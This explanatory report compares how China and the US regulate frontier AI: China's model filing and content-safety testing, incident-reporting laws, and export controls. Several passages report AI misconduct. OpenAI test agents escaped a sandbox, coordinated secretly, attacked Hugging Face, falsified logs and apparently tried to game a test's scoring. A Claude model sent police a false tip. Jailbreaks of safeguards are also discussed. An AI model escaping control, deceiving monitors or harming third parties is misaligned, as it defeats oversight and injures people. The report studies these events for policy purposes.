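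Officials keep watching services after launch. Bit Wise's sources described continuing contact between the CAC and providers. On 2 September 2026 the CAC reported that it had told the operators of several of the largest chatbots, including ByteDance's Doubao and Tencent's Yuanbao, to check their services and improve their blocking of content harmful to minors, according to Yangcheng Pai's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026).

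### The test behind the filing

Companies base their self-assessment on the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard developed from TC260's *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), a technical document known as TC260-003. It is formally a recommendation, but its introduction connects it directly to filing and registration.

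Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values," including incitement to subversion, damage to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or leaking trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, including privacy, reputation and health
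- two kinds of bad answer, inaccurate and unreliable, in sensitive services such as medical information

The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others. Those minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can choose how to divide the remaining questions, at least 870, among the risks. It should update the bank every month.

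Two smaller question banks, with at least 500 questions each, test whether the chatbot refuses only when it should. One contains questions that it should refuse, all about political or discrimination risks. The other contains questions that it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything that sounds political.

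The company also checks its training data. It examines a sample from each website or other source before and after collecting the data, and must not use the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy." Then it samples the training data as a whole. People check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and software checks at least a tenth of the total.

| Check | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
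|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items in all; at least 96% acceptable | 4,000 items of each type; at least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the total; at least 98% acceptable | 10% of each type; at least 98% acceptable |
| Answers | 1,000 questions for each of three checks (people, keywords and a classifier); at least 90% acceptable | 1,000 questions for people and 1,000 for software; at least 90% acceptable |
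| Questions to refuse | 300 questions; at least 95% refused | Same |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions; at most 5% refused | Same |
| Building on another company's model | The model must have completed filing | No such requirement |

The 90 percent rate for answers is a requirement in the main text of the 2025 standard, while the 96, 98, 95 and 5 percent figures are in an appendix of reference methods for assessors.

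Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, found that provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard requires. When the standard was still a draft, NetEase recommended using 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and aiming for a refusal rate of at least 97 percent.

### A chatbot that fails

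The Guangzhou company draws its samples and gets these results:

| Check | Result | Required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers checked by people | 932 of 1,000 acceptable (93.2%) | At least 900 | Pass |
| Answers checked by software | 919 of 1,000 acceptable (91.9%) | At least 900 | Pass |
| Questions it should refuse | 288 of 300 refused (96%) | At least 285 | Pass |
| Questions it should answer | 18 of 300 refused (6%) | At most 15 | Fail |

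The chatbot fails on output safety because the standard requires every result to meet its threshold, and the chatbot refuses too many questions that it should answer. The company retrains it to answer more freely and runs the refusal tests again. The chatbot now refuses only 12 of the questions that it should answer, but it refuses 283 of those that it should refuse, two short of the minimum, so the company has to retrain it again.

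A chatbot slightly below the threshold can meet it by chance. One that would refuse 94 percent of all the questions it ought to refuse has a little over a one-in-four chance of refusing at least 285 in a random sample of 300. The company runs the test itself, and the standard does not limit how many samples it may draw. Companies may hire an outside assessor, but according to Bit Wise almost none had done so.

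The 90 percent threshold also applies to all 31 risks combined. A bank of 2,000 questions might include only 20 about harm to people's physical or mental health. A random sample of 1,000 would then contain about ten of them, and a chatbot could give harmful answers to all of them and still pass.

The standard also does not require testers to try to trick the model. They ask a question and score the answer, so a chatbot can pass and still answer a request it should refuse when a user rewords it. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter requirements, given how quickly Chinese companies release new versions. The live tests by officials are a check on companies that cheat or are careless, but nobody outside the process knows how thorough the tests are.

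### Whether any step tests for dangerous capabilities

The standard contains no such test. Some of its listed risks overlap with frontier dangers. For example, a company could include a question about making a bomb under terrorism or national security. But the assessor would record whether the answer contained prohibited content, not whether the instructions would work. A question-and-answer test is also almost no help in judging what a model could do as an agent with access to a computer. The standard does require companies to look for backdoors and software flaws, but the purpose is to protect the model from attackers, not to prevent it from harming people.

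TC260-003 went slightly further, telling providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay particular attention to its possible use for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test or threshold to this advice. TC260 dropped the passage from the draft national standard in May 2024, and the final version does not restore it. The passage was the only reference to such risks in TC260's standard for approving products, and TC260 removed it while its guidance framework was beginning to discuss loss of control.

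No published account suggests that officials test for dangerous capabilities in their live sessions, and the police inspections described below found companies preparing for something other than such tests. Officials could still be running them without announcing it.

### What the procedure leaves out

The 2023 measures cover only services for the public in mainland China, so research, internal use, and services that Chinese companies sell only to customers abroad need no filing. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch overseas first while waiting for a decision at home.

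Services for business customers are less clearly exempt from filing. "Public" is interpreted very broadly in China, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, and industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials had asked for filings for some products meant only for companies. A cautious provider would probably ask the provincial office before assuming it is exempt.

Publishing a model's weights also falls outside the procedure on most readings. The duty to file arises later, when someone in China uses the weights to run a public chatbot, and it falls on the chatbot's operator. Many developers of open-weight models also run chatbots in China, so their models go through filing, but the measures don't require them to wait for a filing number before publishing the weights.

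In July 2026 TC260 advised organizations that deploy AI agents to choose models that have completed filing, according to DLA Piper. This may put some commercial pressure to file on developers that want Chinese companies to use their weights. The advice does not affect foreign users or anyone who wants a model for an attack.

### The 2026 inspections

During 2026, the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau also had local police inspect models and services that had already been filed or registered, under new measures on cyberspace inspections. The bureau reported the results on 6 December in a statement carried by National Business Daily's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026).

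The police found weaknesses in information, network and data security that had a common cause. Most operators were still focusing their protective efforts on making models "say fewer wrong things," and lacked verifiable controls over what happened to outputs and data. This is a fairly predictable result of the filing procedure, which requires companies to score 90 percent on 31 mostly content-related risks to get a filing number.

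The bureau told operators that filing is "an entry procedure, not proof of safety." It added that an application is not compliant just because its underlying model has been filed. The application's operator is also a service provider and must complete its own registration and safety assessment. This seems stricter than the Guangzhou guide, under which operators applying for registration do not have to submit an assessment report. An operator could satisfy both by carrying out the assessment and keeping a record of it.

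Police also found companies that had bought security equipment they never used or written policies nobody followed. The bureau called this the most common false appearance of compliance. It warned that if a company cannot prove it has carried out a policy, police may treat the policy as evidence of poor management. It recommended that companies detect the intent behind high-risk requests and fix ordinary security flaws before launch, and not use the novelty of AI as an excuse.

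The statement omits the number of models inspected, the names of the companies and the penalties. The ministry published totals in September, including 38,000 administrative cases, but Beijing News' *公安部公布网络安全行政执法10起典型案例* (2026) shows that these cover network and data security in general. The finding about misplaced effort is still useful, because the ministry had little reason to invent a criticism of a system that another part of the government runs. But the police were looking at security and data handling, and the statement does not mention any test of how well the models themselves could hack.

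### Adding capability tests to the filing

In *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, independent researcher Hogue-Spears argues that Beijing could start testing for such capabilities through the filing procedure without passing a new law. The CAC would need new standards to define which models require a capability review and what evidence developers must submit. It could also tighten the rules on retrained models and set conditions on who may use a service. Hogue-Spears thinks this would require "no new legal theory."

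The wording of the 2023 measures supports this. Article 17 requires a security assessment without limiting it to content, and Article 1 lists national security among the measures' purposes. Article 16 tells ministries to write graded rules for different services. Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and to give them technical help. A company might object that the assessment was designed for services that influence public opinion, but it would have to raise that objection with the office whose approval it needed.

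Models that run on phones and other devices also offer a recent precedent. TC260-003 had no section on them, but the 2025 standard added one, and the seven phone makers completed their filings the following July under the same 2023 measures. The large-model filing similarly developed through practice rather than legislation. Singer and Sheehan point out that CAC officials had already learned from the earlier algorithm rules what information was useful and which interventions were technically feasible.

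The practical obstacles are greater than the legal ones. Officials completed about two filings a day in September and October, and local offices registered nearly four applications a day. They could not evaluate the capabilities of every model with practice networks and expert testers. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was already struggling with the number of filings and was considering a fuller review for high-risk models only. Capability tests would also have to be limited to certain models, which officials could select using the grading by level of intelligence proposed in Framework 3.0.

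Self-assessment would also work badly for dangerous capabilities. A company that tests its chatbot for forbidden content wants to find bad answers before officials do, but a company that tests its model for hacking ability has an incentive not to try very hard, because a low score gets the model approved. Officials would have to run the tests themselves or appoint an independent tester. One option is Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has tested models for cyberattack and self-replication and helped draft TC260-003.

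The argument is weakest for open weights, which Hogue-Spears accepts would be the hardest case. New standards can change what officials test when a company files, but they cannot make a company file if the measures do not cover what it is doing. The CAC and the other ministries would have to amend the measures to cover internal use or the publication of weights. That would not require a law from the National People's Congress, but it would turn a rule about public services into a rule about models. Without that change, a developer could publish the weights of a model as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro and take the capability test only when it later applied to launch a chatbot.

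## What developers must disclose and report

California requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety plan, send the state confidential summaries of internal risks, and report certain serious incidents within 15 days. China does not require a published safety plan, but it requires companies to report a serious network incident within one to four hours. The US federal government has no general reporting rule for frontier models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials concluded that state law did not require a report.

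| Duty | Who | To whom | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan (SB 53) | Large frontier developers | The public | 30 days for changes | $1 million per violation |
| Transparency report (SB 53) | All frontier developers | The public | Day of release | $1 million, large developers only |
| Summary of internal risks (SB 53) | Large frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | $1 million per violation |
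| Critical safety incident (SB 53) | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million, large developers only |
| Critical safety incident (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | All frontier developers | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million; large developers only |
| Serious network incident (China) | Network operators | Usually the provincial cyberspace office | Four hours, or one for critical infrastructure | 10 million yuan in the gravest cases |

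### Published safety plans

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety plan on their websites. The plan, called a "frontier AI framework," must address ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally.

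The law mostly lets the company decide what its framework says. For example, the framework must describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, but the company does not have to hire any. Once the framework is public, though, the company must follow it. The company must also review the framework every year. It may change the framework, even to weaken its commitments, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

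The second public document is a transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model, can serve as the report. Because the deadline is the day of release, outsiders may get no time to read the report before the model is on sale. Developers don't have to publish a report for a model they use only internally.

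Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time.

At first these rules covered very few companies. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) found that on 26 January OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, and that only OpenAI counted as large. Other companies may have crossed the threshold since, or done so without announcing it.

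The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same publication duties, but requires large developers to describe their plans "in detail." They must also tell the state who owns them, renew that statement every two years, and pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will supervise them. A company that doesn't file the statement can be fined $1,000 a day. The office can also write new reporting rules, which is important because a statute in this field can go out of date within months.

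Illinois enacted a third state law on frontier AI in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that it requires independent third-party audits, which California and New York do not. The safety-plan and audit duties begin in January 2028.

China's 2023 generative AI measures require providers of services offered to the public to publish the intended users, settings and purposes of those services, which resembles the basic part of California's transparency report. No Chinese rule requires a developer to publish how it would recognize a dangerous capability or how it would respond to one.

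### Confidential reports and whistleblowers

SB 53 also requires large developers to send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. They must do this every three months unless they inform the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. In New York, the state's own office has to agree to a different schedule.

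Both states keep these summaries out of public records. New York allows its office to share them with other government bodies, while California's sharing provision covers only incident reports and whistleblower reports. In China, the main confidential report is the filing a provider makes before launching a public service.

Employees can also inform the government. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act, but not reports to journalists.

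The protection covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who found evidence of a cover-up would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Covered employees are well protected, however. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

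The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, earlier drafts included whistleblower protection and third-party audits, but the final version has neither. Illinois's law includes whistleblower duties, which begin in January 2027.

### Incident reports in the United States

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, as any of four events:

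- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

The last event does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that deception. It is the only one of the four that developers may have to report before any harm has occurred. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was injured, the theft alone would not be a reportable incident under SB 53.

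A frontier developer in California must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are confidential, but from January 2027 the office must publish an anonymized summary every year.

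New York has the same 24-hour rule but shortens the ordinary deadline to 72 hours. The period can start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging the investigation. Illinois chose the same two deadlines, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*.

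In both California and New York, only the attorney general can sue for these fines, and the provisions on fines mention only large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law without risking a fine under it. For a large developer, California's maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Publicity, or a lawsuit under a different law, may deter developers more.

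California has not publicly fined anyone under SB 53. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

No federal law specifically requires a frontier developer to publish a safety plan or report a dangerous model. The testing process under the June 2026 order is voluntary, and President Trump revoked the Biden order that had required some reports. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for "mandatory disclosure of security incidents," as Fortune (2026) reported. General federal laws can still apply. For example, a listed company may have to disclose a breach if it matters to investors. If the federal government adopts a rule on AI incidents equivalent to the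 state rules, California and New York both allow their offices to accept compliance with it instead.

### Incident reports in China

The CAC issued national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. They apply to all network operators in China, including foreign companies, according to Morgan Lewis (2025). They therefore cover AI developers that run servers in China, on the same terms as other operators.

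The duty to report starts with incidents the measures call "relatively major," such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information. Most companies have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office. Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power and telecommunications networks, have one hour to tell the department responsible for them and the police. For the more serious grades, that department must inform the national authorities within 30 minutes (Mayer Brown, 2025). According to DLA Piper (2025), state bodies have two hours, and anyone who suspects a crime must also tell the local police. A fuller report is due later.

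The measures do not specify when the period starts. Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* concludes from earlier CAC guidance that it probably starts when the operator becomes aware of the incident.

These deadlines are much shorter than the American ones, but they apply to damage to networks and data. The duty to report also falls most clearly on the operator of the affected network. If a Chinese laboratory's agent broke into another company, the victim would have to report a sufficiently serious breach, but it is less clear whether the laboratory would also have to.

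The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, contains the general duty to report incidents and raises the maximum fines to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. Its new AI clause commits the state to strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision, but does not require developers to report anything.

The 2023 measures contain a reporting duty specific to AI. Providers that discover illegal content, or users breaking the law with their service, must act and inform the authorities. A provider would therefore have to report a customer's use of its chatbot to write attack code, but not a finding by its own engineers that the model could write such code.

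The CAC's public complaint channel, which dates from June 2026, gives officials another source of information. Users can complain only about what they encounter, so the channel is unlikely to reveal anything about an unreleased model. China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, lists AI safety among the matters officials should prepare for. Such a plan helps officials organize their response to an accident, but it doesn't require developers to warn them about a capability that could cause one.

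### One incident under each deadline

Suppose a large frontier developer has offices in San Francisco and New York and runs a medical-records service in Shanghai. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, San Francisco time, its engineers discover that an agent doing ordinary internal work has escaped their control. It has leaked the records of 1.2 million patients from the Shanghai servers and disrupted equipment at a hospital, injuring one person. The agent is still running, and other patients are in danger.

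| Deadline, San Francisco time | Report to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10 a.m. | The responsible Chinese department and police | One-hour rule, if the servers are critical infrastructure |
| Monday, 1 p.m. | Shanghai's cyberspace office | Four-hour rule, if they are not |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Police or another suitable authority | 24-hour rule in SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72-hour rule |
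| Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15-day rule |

The Chinese report could be due before the engineers know which model was responsible. California's office might not receive its report for two weeks, although the police would already know about the incident. The leak of more than a million records triggers the Chinese duty, while the patient's injury triggers the ordinary American ones. If the agent had leaked the records without hurting anyone, the company would still have only hours to report in China, but might not have to report to California or New York.

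None of these deadlines applies if the engineers find only that an unreleased model could do all this, based on a test in a sealed network.

### A dangerous capability found in the laboratory

Of the American reporting requirements, California's quarterly summaries are the most likely to cover such a finding. If the company uses the model internally and assesses the resulting catastrophic risk, it must send the state a summary of that assessment, perhaps three months later. If it has only tested the model and not yet used it for other work, it could argue that it has nothing to send. The finding might otherwise become public in the transparency report, but only when the company releases the model.

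A covered employee who reasonably believed that the model posed a specific and substantial danger could tell the attorney general much sooner, even the same day. SB 53 would protect that employee but would not require the report.

China's incident measures, Cybersecurity Law and emergency plan impose no corresponding duty, and the standard behind its filing procedure would not reveal such a finding.

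Developers sometimes disclose such findings voluntarily. In August 2026 OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had set the threshold itself and chosen when to make the announcement.

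### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Hugging Face was the first to make the attack public, on 16 July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests.

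OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. A spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. In a longer report published on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had also compromised part of its own research infrastructure. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face, however, found that the intruders had accessed five of its customers' datasets.

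The nonprofit evaluator METR, working with Redwood Research, published an independent investigation in late August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some had falsified parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, but METR's best guess was that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

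According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. The report is good evidence of what the agents did during those days, but it cannot settle what OpenAI's managers knew or whether they responded quickly enough.

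Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

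SB 53's exclusion for safety evaluations covers only deception, and only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior." KQED partly attributes the gap to this exclusion, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. A stronger reason for not requiring a report is that nobody was known to have died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The remaining provision covers models that deceive their developers. Falsifying logs looks very much like deception intended to defeat monitoring, and an attack on another company by hundreds of agents is some evidence of increased catastrophic risk. A developer could reply that breaking into a website for sharing models is far less serious than killing 50 people. The office first gave its view more than two weeks before OpenAI published its full report, and no court has ruled on the question.

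Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and those did not trigger the law either. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request covered conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information, which would almost certainly include the Hugging Face intrusion.

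### California's lawsuit

A coalition of state attorneys general demanded more information from OpenAI in August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th, and sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored or missed signs of the escape in the weeks before the attack. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these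 incidents.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by refusing to detail all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If SB 53 had required developers to report each loss of control, the state would not have needed a subpoena to learn how many there had been.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singles out one company over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office, as *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* reports (Boone, 2026). The court has not yet decided which account is right.

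The complaint's title page cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so Bonta does not have to prove that the intrusion was a critical safety incident. The allegation that OpenAI broke its internal policies could also matter under SB 53 if those policies are part of its published framework.

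Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations. The fines are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents against both defendants, the fines would total $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted every customer misled by a false safety statement. For a company of OpenAI's size, a court order about how it tests models would probably matter more than a $400,000 fine.

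### Claude's false police tip

A less serious incident at Anthropic took much longer to become public. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October in a report on unintended actions by its models during evaluations and internal use. The website had marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic judged the overall impact of the reported incidents to be minimal. Fortune reported that month that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable" (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*).

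The tip would not have met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody was injured and a false message to the police falls far short of a catastrophe. A shorter legal deadline might not have helped either, because the 15-day period starts only when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI had the same problem in July. By its own account, it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

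## Government powers to restrict or withdraw a model

No federal law lets the US government order a dangerous model off the American market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to achieve nearly the same result, and Anthropic had to switch off two models for customers worldwide. Chinese regulators have an explicit power to suspend an AI service that breaks their rules, but only if it serves the public in mainland China. Since October China has also required companies to register before they transfer certain AI technology abroad. These powers work on a model that runs on its developer's own servers, but neither government can recall weights that a developer has published.

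### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shortly before the order. Fable was for the general public and had safeguards against hacking, while Mythos was for cybersecurity professionals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, the US government, UK AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours in the weeks before the launch trying to get around Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

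On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*.

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled them for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

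Accounts of the safeguard failure differ. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that an American company had warned senior officials of a way past the guardrails. The method supposedly unlocked unrestricted hacking abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing working attack code. Anthropic said the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The letter gave no technical details, so outsiders cannot use it to settle the disagreement.

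Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to the standard behind it. The company argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses, so a government that recalled models over them would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had tried to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find, and to catch the rest by monitoring, for which it had begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days. This is a reasonable defense against most misuse, but it is weaker against an intruder who needs only one useful flaw and can use it before anyone notices.

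The company wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

The government lifted the license requirement in stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not mention Fable. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, a third letter removed the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

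By 1 July, Anthropic no longer needed a license for either model. A week later, however, only some "trusted" American organizations could use Mythos, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The same report says the controls on Fable ended after new safeguards were in place. If so, the government got a safety improvement, though it never published how much improvement it required.

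### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When an engineer in Toronto asks Fable a question, the model's weights stay on a server and only text is sent back. Export law clearly applies when a company sends controlled technical drawings abroad, but it is much less clear that sending this text counts as an export.

The first letter relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations let the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a specific company that it needs a license because an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. The bureau can send one confidentially, without first publishing a rule for the whole industry.

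To apply these provisions to Fable's ordinary customers, the department has to establish several points:

1. **The model is controlled technology.** The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter does not identify the other item.
2. **Access to the model is a "release" of that technology.** A release to a foreign national on American soil counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export.
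3. **The requirement can cover every foreigner.** The military intelligence provision concerns a defined set of countries, yet the letter applied to Canadians and Britons as well.

The second point is the hardest for the department. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the bureau has traditionally treated a release as the transfer of something that reveals the technology, typically source code. In a 2016 rule, the bureau said that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

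The bureau's earlier advice also suggests that it lacks power over remote access. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control if no technology or source code was transferred. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when Mayer Brown wrote in late June. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau this power, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau did not have it.

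The department's best argument is that distillation could eventually transfer some of the technology to a foreign laboratory that has only online access. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and others of distilling its models. But the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chatbot's answer a release of the technology.

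The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that an individual answer could itself be controlled technology if, for example, it gave detailed instructions for making an item that export law already restricts. This would avoid the question of release, because the user receives the answer. It would not justify the June letter as written, because the letter restricted two named models, not particular answers.

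The department could have listed frontier models as a controlled category instead. A January 2025 rule would have done this for model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Treasury could also have used sanctions, which already restrict some cloud services for Russia. However, the sanctions statute protects "informational materials," and Fable's answers arguably qualify.

The department's case is stronger on the facts than on the law. Mayer Brown accepts that, given what the models could reportedly do, the risk from foreign military intelligence had a factual basis. The legal case is also stronger for restricting people who can handle the model weights. They include some of Anthropic's foreign employees, whom Lutnick exempted from the Mythos restrictions before the general public regained any access.

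Even if a court accepted every part of the theory, export law would be an odd substitute for a safety recall, because it restricts foreigners but leaves an American criminal free to use the same model. Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that had verified its customers' nationality could have complied with the same letter and kept selling to Americans.

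### Speed, reasons and appeal

The government moved very quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Speed is an advantage if a model really is helping people break into hospitals, but it also meant that Anthropic could not answer the evidence before losing two products.

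The government gave few reasons. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The public learned the legal grounds on 16 June, when Bloomberg published the letter. The letter did not explain what military intelligence use the models would enable. Other developers could not tell from this information what would have kept their own models on the market. Mayer Brown points out that the bureau could publish a control with technical parameters, which would at least show every developer the threshold at which the government becomes concerned.

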